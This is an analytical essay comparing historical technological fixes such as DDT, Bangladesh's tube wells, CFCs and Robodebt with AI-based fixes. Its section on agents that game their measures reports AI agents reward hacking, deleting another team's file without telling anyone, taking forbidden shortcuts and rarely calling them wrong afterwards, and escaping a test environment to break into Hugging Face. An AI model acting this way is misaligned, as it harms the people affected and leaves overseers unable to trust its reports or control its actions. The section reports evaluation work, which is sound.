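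The scientists' survey has also revived an argument about whether social measures would work any better than technology. In *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris*, the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson (2026) responds to critics who doubt that they would. The critics point out that few societies have deliberately reduced their consumption on a large scale, whereas solar power went from marginal to widespread. They also worry that demanding changes in lifestyle will turn voters against climate policy altogether. Anderson agrees that the world needs new technology very quickly, but he argues that staying below 2°C of warming would require emissions to fall faster than they did at the height of the Covid pandemic, year after year. He thinks technology alone cannot be built fast enough, so wealthy people in particular would also have to use less energy.

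The critics are right that social change is uncertain, but Anderson's point about time applies especially to technologies that AI has yet to invent. A fusion plant that opens in 2045 cannot undo the warming from coal burned in 2030. Climate plans have relied on future technologies before. Jacobin notes that the economist William Nordhaus assumed in 2013 that a future "backstop technology" could replace all fossil fuels, and that in more recent models, carbon removal grows a thousandfold within two or three decades.

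Historians of the malaria campaign could name the measures that programmes dropped because they trusted DDT. No comparable record exists yet for AI and the climate. According to Joshi, Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended a weaker emissions target for 2035 partly because of the electricity that data centres would use. Clear evidence that AI had deterred climate action would be a government weakening a target or postponing a carbon tax because it expected AI to reduce emissions later.

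## What separated the fixes that worked from those that failed

Most of the fixes in the eight cases did at least part of what their promoters promised, and some of the worst harm came from fixes that worked very well. The table compares the fixes, with malaria and smallpox on separate rows because the two campaigns ended so differently.

| Case | Benefit | Kind of failure | Who bore the harm | Delay before anyone noticed | Repair |
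|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | Consumers in rich countries keep roughly 60 to 80 percent of the expected saving | Rebound | People harmed by the extra fuel use; wildlife and astronomers, if LEDs brightened the sky | None for modern programmes | Fuel taxes and caps, where governments use them |
| Tube wells | Nearly germ-free water for most of rural Bangladesh | Displaced harm (arsenic) | Rural families, mostly adults decades later | From the 1970s to 1987 | Testing, switching wells, deep wells |
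| CFCs | Refrigerators that did not poison their owners | Displaced harm, then replacement hazards | People worldwide | 44 years | Montreal Protocol |
| Green Revolution | Infant mortality lower by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points | Displaced harm (groundwater, farm chemicals) | Small farmers, future farmers, some infants | About 20 years for groundwater | Little so far in Punjab |
| Malaria campaign | Malaria eliminated in 25 countries | Resistance, deterred action | People in places where malaria returned | None for resistance; about four years for Sri Lanka's weak surveillance | Targeted spraying, nets, prompt treatment |
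| Smallpox campaign | End of the disease | Vaccination totals that hid unprotected groups; coercion | People the teams missed, and people they forced | About two years | Searching for cases and vaccinating around them |
| AI tutors | Anything from a loss to a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations | Low use, copied answers | Students | Weeks or months, in trials | Hints in place of answers, teacher-led lessons |
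| Automated welfare checks | No clear net saving | Proxy measure treated as proof | Claimants with irregular work, migrant families | None for Robodebt | Court orders and compensation; in Amsterdam, an early stop |
| AI for the climate | Energy savings of 8 to 40 percent in some buildings | Possible rebound and deterred action | Not yet known | Not yet known | None so far |

Slow response was often a bigger problem than slow discovery. Before the programmes began, Jevons had described rebound, mosquitoes in Greece were surviving DDT, and lawyers had advised against Robodebt. Arsenic in West Bengal's groundwater was a recognised problem by 1983, according to *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years*. The Bangladeshi government acknowledged its own arsenic problem ten years later, then took another eight years to begin its main testing campaign, in 2001. Punjab has gone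 forty years without acting on its committee's main advice. Only CFCs caused a harm that no available test could have revealed at the start.

### Scoring the cases against the three rules

By Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, a promising fix contains the cause of the desired effect, produces results that people can judge by clear criteria, and has a standard core that engineers can improve. Almudi and colleagues, the economists who formalised the rules, turn these judgements into a single score between 0 and 1. They count low compliance with a rule as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. For a cautious decision maker, each value p gives a level of confidence

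g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

which comes to about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. If the three rules have equal weight, the overall score is

F = (g₁ × g₂ × g₃)^(1/3)

High-yielding seeds, for example, are only part of what produces a bigger harvest, because they also need fertiliser and water, so they score 0.5 on this rule. They score 0.9 on each of the other two, which gives an overall score of (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9)^(1/3), or 0.74. Because the formula multiplies the three scores, a low score on one rule reduces the overall score sharply, and a zero on any rule makes it zero.

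| Fix and goal | Contains the cause | Clear criteria | Standard core | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine, to end smallpox | High | High | High | 0.90 |
| DDT, to end malaria | High | High | High | 0.90 |
| Tube wells, to avoid germs in water | High | High | High | 0.90 |
| CFCs, to make refrigerators safe | High | High | High | 0.90 |
| High-yielding seeds, to grow more food | Medium | High | High | 0.74 |
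| Efficient machines, to cut total energy use | Medium | Medium | High | 0.61 |
| AI controls, to cut emissions | Medium | Medium | Medium | 0.50 |
| AI tutors, to teach mathematics | Low | High | Medium | 0.36 |
| Automated checks, to find wrong welfare claims | Low | Low | Medium | 0.18 |

The rules match the outcomes well at the bottom of the table. Welfare checks and tutors have the lowest scores and the weakest or least consistent results, and energy efficiency is in the middle on both. The four fixes at the top all score 0.90 but had very different histories. The vaccine ended smallpox. DDT eliminated malaria in some countries and then lost much of its effect in others. Tube wells and CFCs did what their promoters promised, by undisputed criteria, and still caused serious harm. A high score is therefore no evidence that a fix is safe or that its effect will last.

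These scores also benefit from hindsight. A malariologist in 1955 would probably have given DDT the same scores, but the officials who planned Robodebt would surely have rated it much higher than 0.18. They thought tax records revealed hidden income and the money recovered was a clear measure of success. Anyone who uses the rules before a launch therefore needs scores from people who don't depend on the project, including some who know how the affected people live.

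### What the rules can and cannot do

Almudi and colleagues argue that meeting the rules does not guarantee technical progress, because innovation always involves surprises. Progress is also possible without meeting them, as when Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory to guide him or a standard design to improve. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out weak options, then funding several of the remaining ones in parallel.

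Almudi and colleagues illustrate this with dyes. Traditional dyes from plants and insects score 0.18, because makers did not know the chemistry and their methods varied by region. The synthetic dyes of the later nineteenth century score 0.90, and they did take over the market. But this is a weak test, because the researchers knew which dyes had won when they chose the scores.

Almudi and colleagues' other example, large-scale electricity storage, was still an open question when they wrote. Batteries scored 0.50, pumped hydropower 0.36, and flywheels, compressed air and superconducting magnets between 0.10 and 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, a cautious government would fund only batteries. A second formula, for a decision maker more willing to try something new, raises batteries to 0.62 and pumped hydropower to 0.54, so both would pass. Companies now install tens of gigawatts of grid batteries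 every year, so the ranking looks right, but Almudi and colleagues appear to have been too pessimistic when they marked batteries down because they considered storage on that scale physically unfeasible.

The formula is also a poor way to choose basic research. Volta's battery might have scored close to zero, so the screen would probably have rejected one of the most useful inventions in history. Such mistakes may be acceptable for a government with a limited budget and a deadline.

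According to Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change in 2008 and concluded that research should focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper and spread around the world, while air capture still removes a negligible share of emissions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because governments spent much more on promoting solar power. But it exposes a gap in the rules, which don't consider whether anyone will pay for the result, as people readily do for electricity but not for carbon removal.

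### Four differences that the rules leave out

The cases suggest that a fix's success also depends on whether somebody measures its harm. Air monitoring exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, and testing a modest sample of wells in the early 1980s could have exposed the arsenic. Measurement also has to continue. In Bangladesh, people kept drilling wells after the main testing campaign ended in 2004, and *Impact on arsenic exposure of a growing proportion of untested wells* describes a rising share of untested wells.

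The target's ability to adapt helps explain why DDT and the smallpox vaccine had such different results despite having the same score. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) give two reasons why germs overcome drugs much more often than they overcome vaccines. People usually take a drug after the germs have multiplied, when some may already carry a helpful mutation, whereas a vaccine acts before that. A drug also tends to attack a germ at very few points, while a vaccine prompts the immune system to attack many, so a single mutation is less likely to be enough to overcome a vaccine. DDT was like a drug in this second way, since it killed mosquitoes mainly by acting on one part of their nerve cells.

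People can adapt too, and much faster than mosquitoes. Drivers with efficient cars travel further, and students with a chatbot copy its answers. A fix that relies on people behaving as before is therefore fragile if it changes what they gain from that behaviour.

Money also affects how long a harmful fix lasts. DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs, while farmers, grain agents and the state government in Punjab all gain from growing rice. The Washoe copper smelter in Montana, which *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes as a textbook case, shows that measuring a harm is not enough to end it. Cattle began dying within months of the smelter's opening in 1902, and autopsies soon identified arsenic from its smoke. In 1923 the owner, the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, installed a device that cut arsenic emissions to about a third. The device also turned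 part of the pollution into a product, which the company sold to makers of insecticides for farms in the American South. By one estimate the smelter still released about 25 tons of arsenic a day. When it closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic dust remained, and in 1987 the US government moved the residents of a nearby community away.

The last difference is how much the fixes relied on institutions. Smallpox vaccinators needed laboratories to test each batch of vaccine, and seeds needed canals, credit and guaranteed prices. Fixes that people can adopt on their own, such as the private wells in Bangladesh, spread faster but may leave nobody responsible for the consequences.

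These explanations are plausible, but the cases can't show how much each one matters. CFCs, for example, differed from Punjab's rice in who profited, but also in how easily outsiders could measure the damage and how many people had to change. Even if each of the four differences were a yes or no, they could combine in sixteen ways, and the comparison has only nine rows.

### How far can cases support a prediction?

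A single case can show that something is possible. Sri Lanka's second campaign shows that a country can recover from a malaria resurgence, and CFCs show that a chemical can be harmless to breathe and still be unsafe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars of AI policy use nuclear history in this way, partly for precedents, such as serious proposals in the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, and partly for warnings. Neither use requires AI to be much like a bomb. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons about transparency from the oil and tobacco industries, but denies that AI companies must have the same motives or follow the same path.

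Cases are much less useful for estimating how often something happens, because authors choose them for a reason. Suppose engineers try 200 technological fixes and 40 fail, a failure rate of 20 percent. If a book describes 30 of the failures and 10 of the successes, its failure rate is 75 percent, even though every story in it is true.

The writer included 75 percent of the failures (30 of 40) but only about 6 percent of the successes (10 of 160), so a failure was twelve times as likely to get into the book. A reader who knew those two percentages could calculate the true failure rate, but readers almost never know them. Adding more stories chosen the same way would not help.

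Academic journals can produce the opposite error. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, cites an estimate that statistically significant results are over 30 times more likely to be published than other results. If 200 programmes are tested, 40 work, and journals publish 30 of those successes but only 4 of the 160 failures, the published success rate is 88 percent, while the true rate is 20 percent.

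Selection can also mislead people about causes. Several scholars concluded that controlling workers helps an economy grow, because the governments of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all restricted trade unions and strikes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested this claim by scoring developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and comparing the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a sample that included slow-growing countries from other regions, it accounted for 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

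A firm deadline doesn't always help a technological fix succeed. The Montreal Protocol's deadline pushed companies to find substitutes, but the malaria campaign's time limit encouraged donors to think they could soon stop paying. Someone who studied only the Montreal Protocol might overestimate the value of deadlines.

### Social measures fail too

A government deciding whether to use a technological fix would need to compare the failure rate of such fixes with that of the laws, campaigns and services it might use instead. Weinberg thought these alternatives went wrong more often but offered no count.

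*Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) draws on a survey of 122 randomised trials in criminal justice from about fifty years, covering programmes such as counselling, job training, intensive probation and boot camps. Only 29 of the trials (24 percent) found a statistically significant benefit. If none of the programmes had any effect, chance alone should have produced about three such results, so some of them probably worked. But successes rarely held up elsewhere. In Minneapolis, arresting people accused of domestic violence seemed to reduce repeat incidents, and the finding helped spread mandatory arrest laws across the United States. Only one of six later trials in other places found a significant benefit.

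Stevenson argues that people's circumstances tend to push them back to the path they were already on, and that what works in one place often depends on local conditions. Evaluators in other fields have reached similar conclusions. In the 1980s, the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected effect of a large social programme is zero. In *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2023) considers this somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes. Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* accepts part of Stevenson's criticism but argues that randomised trials have made a big difference to criminal justice policy.

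The 24 percent covers only social measures tested in randomized trials, such as counselling. Researchers can't easily randomize a national seat belt law or a treaty, so such a count would never include some of the most successful social measures, such as the Montreal Protocol. Many of the trials may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. No comparable count exists for technological fixes, so Weinberg's claim remains untested. The alternative to a fix may also be doing nothing. *Technological Fix*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who thought that society often chooses "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all".

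Sætra and Selinger raise three objections to the assumption that every fix must fail. They argue that it treats a pattern of past failures as proof, ignores reasonable disagreement about what counts as success, and plays down both how hard it is to change behaviour quickly and how much a new technology might achieve. The disagreement about success matters in several of these cases. Two people who agree on all the figures may still judge the Green Revolution differently, one mainly by the children who survived and the other by the groundwater those children's grandchildren will lack. However, the objections apply only to critics who claim certainty, not to someone who says that a particular fix will probably fail because its target can adapt and nobody is measuring the harm.

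### When an analogy carries over

A historical case can help predict what a new technology will do if the cause of the earlier result is present again. To check this, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, separate structural consequences, which follow from how the technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. One structural consequence of the printing press was that people could produce thousands of identical texts wherever they used it. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also needed translators and the protection of local princes.

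Most of the failures in the eight cases combine a structural limit with a decision that people made. An annual income total cannot be used to work out what someone earned in a particular fortnight, but treating the fortnightly average as proof of a debt was a decision. Spraying one insecticide widely favours any mosquitoes that can survive it, but nothing about DDT forced governments to close their surveillance programmes.

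A structural consequence should carry over to a new technology that works in the same way, even in a different country or century, but a contingent one should carry over only if the new setting has similar incentives and institutions. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that presenting AI as a panacea can divert investment, research and political attention from other remedies, much as faith in DDT diverted them from other ways of controlling malaria. That outcome is contingent, so the malaria campaign is good evidence for it only where funders again concentrate on one remedy and stop paying for the rest.

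It is not always clear whether an effect comes from a technology itself or from the choices and conditions around it. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether generative AI is opaque because of the way it combines vast amounts of text, or because of developers' choices about publishing their data and studying how their models work. Rebound has both kinds of cause. An efficient machine makes each use cheaper wherever it runs, but the effect on total use depends on incomes, prices and any legal cap. Anyone applying the history of lighting to another technology therefore has to show that the technology makes an activity cheaper and that people want much more of that activity at the lower price.

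## Whether advanced AI would change the pattern

Most of the fixes in the eight cases were single-purpose tools. DDT killed mosquitoes, but people had to notice when it stopped working and decide what to do next. An advanced AI system might study a problem, design a remedy, watch the results and correct its own mistakes. Optimists therefore expect AI to foresee side effects, produce the next repair quickly, help with the institutional work that earlier fixes left undone, and make trials cheap.

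### How much does intelligence help?

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the fullest optimistic case. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects such a system to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei also lists five limits on what intelligence can do. Cells take time to grow and machines take time to build. Data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, governments and people's habits restrict what anyone can do, and physical laws can't be broken. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, because economies involve more human constraints.

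A simple calculation shows why the limits matter. Suppose a remedy needs R years of research and F years of trials, construction and persuasion. If AI makes the research k times faster, the total time is

T = R/k + F

If research takes four years and everything else takes six, making research ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4. Even instant research would leave six years. Optimists and sceptics disagree mainly about whether AI can also shorten the non-research time.

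The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that advanced AI would change the pattern quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies must build products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Electricity brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

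A later post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes access to a product from use of it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. That figure is from 2025, and AI use has grown quickly since.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. AI might help a factory owner redesign the factory, which electricity could not do. But the owner would still have to trust the new design, pay for it and retrain the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them. Their argument seems right for hospitals and governments, but less so for companies that exist mainly as software.

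### Foreseeing side effects

An AI system that had read the scientific literature might have prevented much of the arsenic poisoning in Bangladesh. The limit for arsenic in drinking water and the early reports from West Bengal were available, but nobody in charge of the wells connected them. Amodei gives a similar example from biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes.

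However, better foresight would not have saved Punjab's groundwater or prevented Robodebt, because officials had clear warnings in both cases. Warnings also have to be selective. Suppose a system examines 1,000 possible side effects of a project, of which 50 are real. If it flags 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the others, it gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Officials would have to investigate all 140, and might start to ignore them. A better system would raise fewer false alarms, but only where the relevant data exist, and they did not exist for CFCs in 1930.

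Social effects are particularly hard to predict. AI as Normal Technology cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described how AI might develop up to 2026. He was very accurate about the technology, but his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. He is only one forecaster, but AI companies have also misjudged their own products. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers apparently had not expected people to have.

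### Producing the next repair

Rapid research would be most useful where a repair depends on an invention. Malaria programmes need new insecticides as mosquitoes become resistant. Makers of refrigerants have spent decades replacing one hazardous chemical with another. AI could search far more molecules for one that is safe to breathe, breaks down quickly and leaves no persistent residue.

Some of the evidence would still take years to collect. Nobody knows what a lifetime of drinking small amounts of TFA does, and long-term studies can't run faster than people or animals age. Factories and equipment also take time to replace. A refrigerator can last for 15 years, so old models would keep leaking for years after a laboratory found a perfect refrigerant.

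Many of the other repairs required no invention. Bangladesh had arsenic tests and deep wells, and Punjab could already meter its electricity. These repairs lacked money, political agreement or an official willing to admit a mistake. Faster research might even deter governments from making them.

### Doing the institutional work

AI could do some of the administrative work that earlier fixes lacked, such as keeping records of wells, planning vaccine deliveries and answering questions in any language with enough data. Amodei suggests an AI system that helps people obtain everything the government legally owes them. An adviser to Amsterdam proposed something similar in place of the city's fraud model.

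Amodei also hopes that technology can avoid the need for institutions. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would be easier to distribute than repeated treatment. A gene drive, which spreads an inserted gene through a wild population, might eliminate the mosquitoes without anyone treating millions of people. Weinberg likewise favoured the IUD because it replaced a daily decision with a single one.

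But a gene drive needs collective consent, since it affects everyone who lives near the mosquitoes. Amodei himself observes that individuals usually adopt useful technology eventually, and that the technologies held back most, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Bangladesh's private wells and Punjab's free electricity fit this distinction, which suggests that AI will help most with problems that households can solve on their own.

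His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI. An economy growing at that rate would be about six times as large after ten years. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew about 10 percent a year. Schram (2024), in *The AI Development Fallacy*, replies that top-down development plans have failed for decades, and counts the Green Revolution among them. That is a poor example because the new seeds greatly increased harvests, though they needed heavy public support. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* raises the more specific doubt that the constraints AI is best at removing may not be the main ones holding poor countries back.

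In "Why AI alone cannot fix social problems", an April 2026 essay in the technology magazine Rest of World, Deepak Varuvel Dennison and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University make a related argument from experience with social projects. According to *AI is not a magic wand and it won't fix your problems*, the projects they describe brought meaningful improvements only where the underlying services already worked and people were there to support the software. Elsewhere, they warn, AI can treat the symptoms of a failing institution and hide its decline. Developments Today's *The strongest critique of "AI will fix it" is not anti-technology* stresses that they accept the evidence of productivity gains but argue that introducing AI into a poor community is different from solving its problems.

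An emergency call centre in Ohio shows what can happen without that support. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a service that lets people text 911 and automatically translates their messages. Its promoters advertised 55 languages. The software company had given the centre's staff no data on accuracy, nobody was evaluating the service, and no human translators checked the output. Arabic and Nepali speakers who visited with the researchers in September 2025 had trouble with it. The system was set up for formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It also required Nepali in the Devanagari script, while local Nepali speakers nearly always text in Latin letters.

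The test was informal, involved only two speakers, and did not measure whether anyone was harmed. Newer models may handle both languages better. But a short conversation with local residents would have revealed the problem before the launch, and no one was responsible for arranging one. The centre already had human interpreters for voice calls, so a caller who relied on the text service instead could have been worse off.

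The Philippine education department is using machine learning to predict which students will drop out, with help from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA). IPA's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* explains that the project also improves enrolment records and trains staff to act on the predictions. AI might produce a list of at-risk students in a second, but the list is useless if no teacher has time to visit them, and someone still has to employ those teachers.

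### Running cheap trials

It is easy to test several versions of software at once, as the makers of tutoring programs already do. AI can also design trials, collect the data and analyse the results at low cost. If every ministry could test a policy before adopting it, more schemes might end after a short pilot, as Amsterdam's did.

Social trials often put the people in them at risk, however, and AI does not remove that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess within hours by playing millions of games. Driverless cars also improve through experience, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit to apply to experiments on economic policy, and think it should.

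Testing on old records is safer but can mislead. Epic, an American medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. A trial in a few hospitals would have exposed the error, though the tool would have missed some cases during the trial.

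Cheap trials help most when effects appear quickly and mistakes do little damage. They help much less with a harm like arsenic poisoning, which takes decades to appear no matter how cheaply researchers can analyse the data.

### Which problems have answers that people can check?

AI's strongest results of 2026 are in problems whose answers a computer can check. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. A day later, a version of the proof was ready in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Because such checks are quick, developers can train a model on millions of attempts by rewarding the correct ones, and users can rely on an answer without trusting the system that produced it.

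Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, applies an older distinction between "tame" and "wicked" problems. Tame problems have a stable goal and an agreed test of success. Her example is turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most electricity. In a wicked problem, such as reducing poverty or protecting wildlife, people disagree about the goal and every attempt at a solution changes the situation. The division is less sharp than these names suggest, since researchers have measured some results of work on wicked problems, such as the effect of new seeds on infant deaths. It is more useful to compare problems by how soon a solution can be checked and what the check leaves out.

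| Task | Check | Typical wait | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Lean | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem matters |
| Turning wind turbines | Electricity meter | Minutes to days | Whether the wind farm is in the right place |
| Forecasting a hurricane's path | The storm itself | Up to a week | Whether people leave in time |
| Teaching mathematics | Exam without AI | Weeks to a year | Whether students keep learning later |
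| Finding wrong welfare claims | Investigation | Weeks | Bias in the investigators' judgements |
| Raising national income | No agreed check | Decades | What would have happened otherwise |

Even the proof assistant Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. If that statement differs from the one mathematicians meant, a valid proof can be useless. Mathematicians can usually agree on the right statement, but agreeing on what to aim for is often the hardest part of a social problem.

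Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tasks easiest to measure tend to be the least typical of professional work. A bar exam tests knowledge of the law more than the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a case. AI may therefore advance quickly on the easily measured parts of a social problem while the rest changes little. The danger is that officials then choose goals because AI can optimise them.

### Weather forecasts as a good fit

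Weather forecasting has almost everything that makes a problem suitable for AI. Decades of records are available for training, the outcome is known within days, and forecasters agree on how to measure errors. A forecast also does not change the weather, whereas a prediction about a student or a welfare claimant can change how people treat that person.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were off by about 300 km on average, compared with about 670 km for the main American weather model, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. In September 2026, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that DeepMind's model was beating the center's official path forecasts so far that season, by up to 30 percent at five days, and was about as good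 at predicting storms' strength. Results can vary from season to season, but two good years against strong competition are convincing evidence that the model forecasts hurricanes well.

AI-based forecasts can reach poor people, as they did in India in 2025. Farmers there can lose their seed in a dry spell if they sow before the monsoon has properly begun. The government sent about 38 million farmers text messages forecasting, up to four weeks ahead, when the rains would arrive. The forecasts also correctly warned of a long pause in the monsoon's progress that year.

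Farmers appear to use such information. In a randomised trial covering 250 villages in the state of Telangana, Fiona Burlig and colleagues found that farmers who learned the monsoon would be later than they expected planted less land, while those who got good news invested more. The trial used an older forecasting method, so it supports the value of accurate forecasts rather than of AI in particular. The forecasts also reached farmers through existing institutions, including a government register of farmers and a phone network. A farmer with no savings or credit may not be able to act on good news, and the benefit of a better hurricane forecast still depends on roads, shelters and people's willingness to leave.

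### Agents that game their measures

AI agents can fail in a way that earlier tools could not. A failed vaccine can't falsify the case count, but an agent that people judge by a proxy measure can sometimes improve its score in ways they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. People do this too, as when smallpox vaccinators kept revaccinating the same schoolchildren, but an agent can do it in thousands of places at once.

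In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan, Faisal and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

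| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The wide range of scores is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, and that a buyer's choice of model matters. The small gap between the best model and the next few means less, because a single scenario could account for it. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent.

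A low rate can still produce many failures. If an agent cheated on 0.8 percent of tasks in real use, independently each time, it would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Nobody knows whether the rate in real use would match the rate in tests. It could be lower in work that offers few shortcuts, or higher if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Gray Swan's scenarios also involve computer tasks, where researchers can inspect every action. But an agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might make the list harder to join, and the record might show nothing unusual.

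Government tests show similar limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used another AI model to look for cheating in agents' records, and treats its results as minimum estimates because that model can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures reflect what its tools detected rather than how a model behaves in general. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the British cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. When researchers asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time. An institution therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it followed the rules.

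The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if models cheat at the same rate, because more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA describes this as a prominent case of reward hacking.

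### Fast spread and shared mistakes

A slow harm could reach many more people before anyone sees it if AI spreads quickly. If the number of users doubles every year and a harm takes five years to appear, the number of people exposed will have grown 32-fold by the time the first users show symptoms. If the number of users doubles only every ten years, it will have grown about 1.4-fold. The wells in Bangladesh also spread quickly, since most of those in use in 2000 were less than ten years old.

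The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would provide some protection by giving people time to notice problems, but it would not protect against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Society could therefore face some of AI's dangers well before it gets most of the benefits. Amodei has also become more worried, and in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

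Many organisations using the same model could also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 benefit offices has a 1 percent chance of adopting a faulty rule. If they decide separately, about ten will probably adopt one, and their results will look odd beside the others'. If they all use one model with the same 1 percent chance of a fault, usually none will be wrong, but occasionally all 1,000 will be. The average number of faulty offices is the same, but when the shared model is wrong, there is no correct office for comparison.

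A shared system is easier to correct, in principle. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. That failure was at least obvious. If a widely used medical chatbot wrongly told a few patients in every thousand not to see a doctor, the error might go unnoticed for years, even though the developers could correct the advice in an afternoon.

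### Driverless cars: safer, with more driving

Driverless cars show how an AI system can do its job very well and still have an old side effect. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company's analysis found that they had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes, and about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only one or two over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

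Driverless cars also make travel easier, so people may travel more. Passengers can work or sleep on a long commute, and cars can drive empty to collect the next person. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2019 study that forecasts a 2 to 47 percent increase in household driving, based on how people respond to the cost and time of travel. In an experiment in the San Francisco Bay Area, Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people a free chauffeur for a week to imitate owning a driverless car, and the distance their cars travelled rose by 83 percent. People might travel more during a single week with a free chauffeur than they would in a typical week after several years with a driverless car.

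If injury crashes per mile fell by 80 percent and driving rose by 47 percent, total injury crashes would still fall by 71 percent (1 − 0.2 × 1.47). If driving rose by 83 percent, they would fall by 63 percent.

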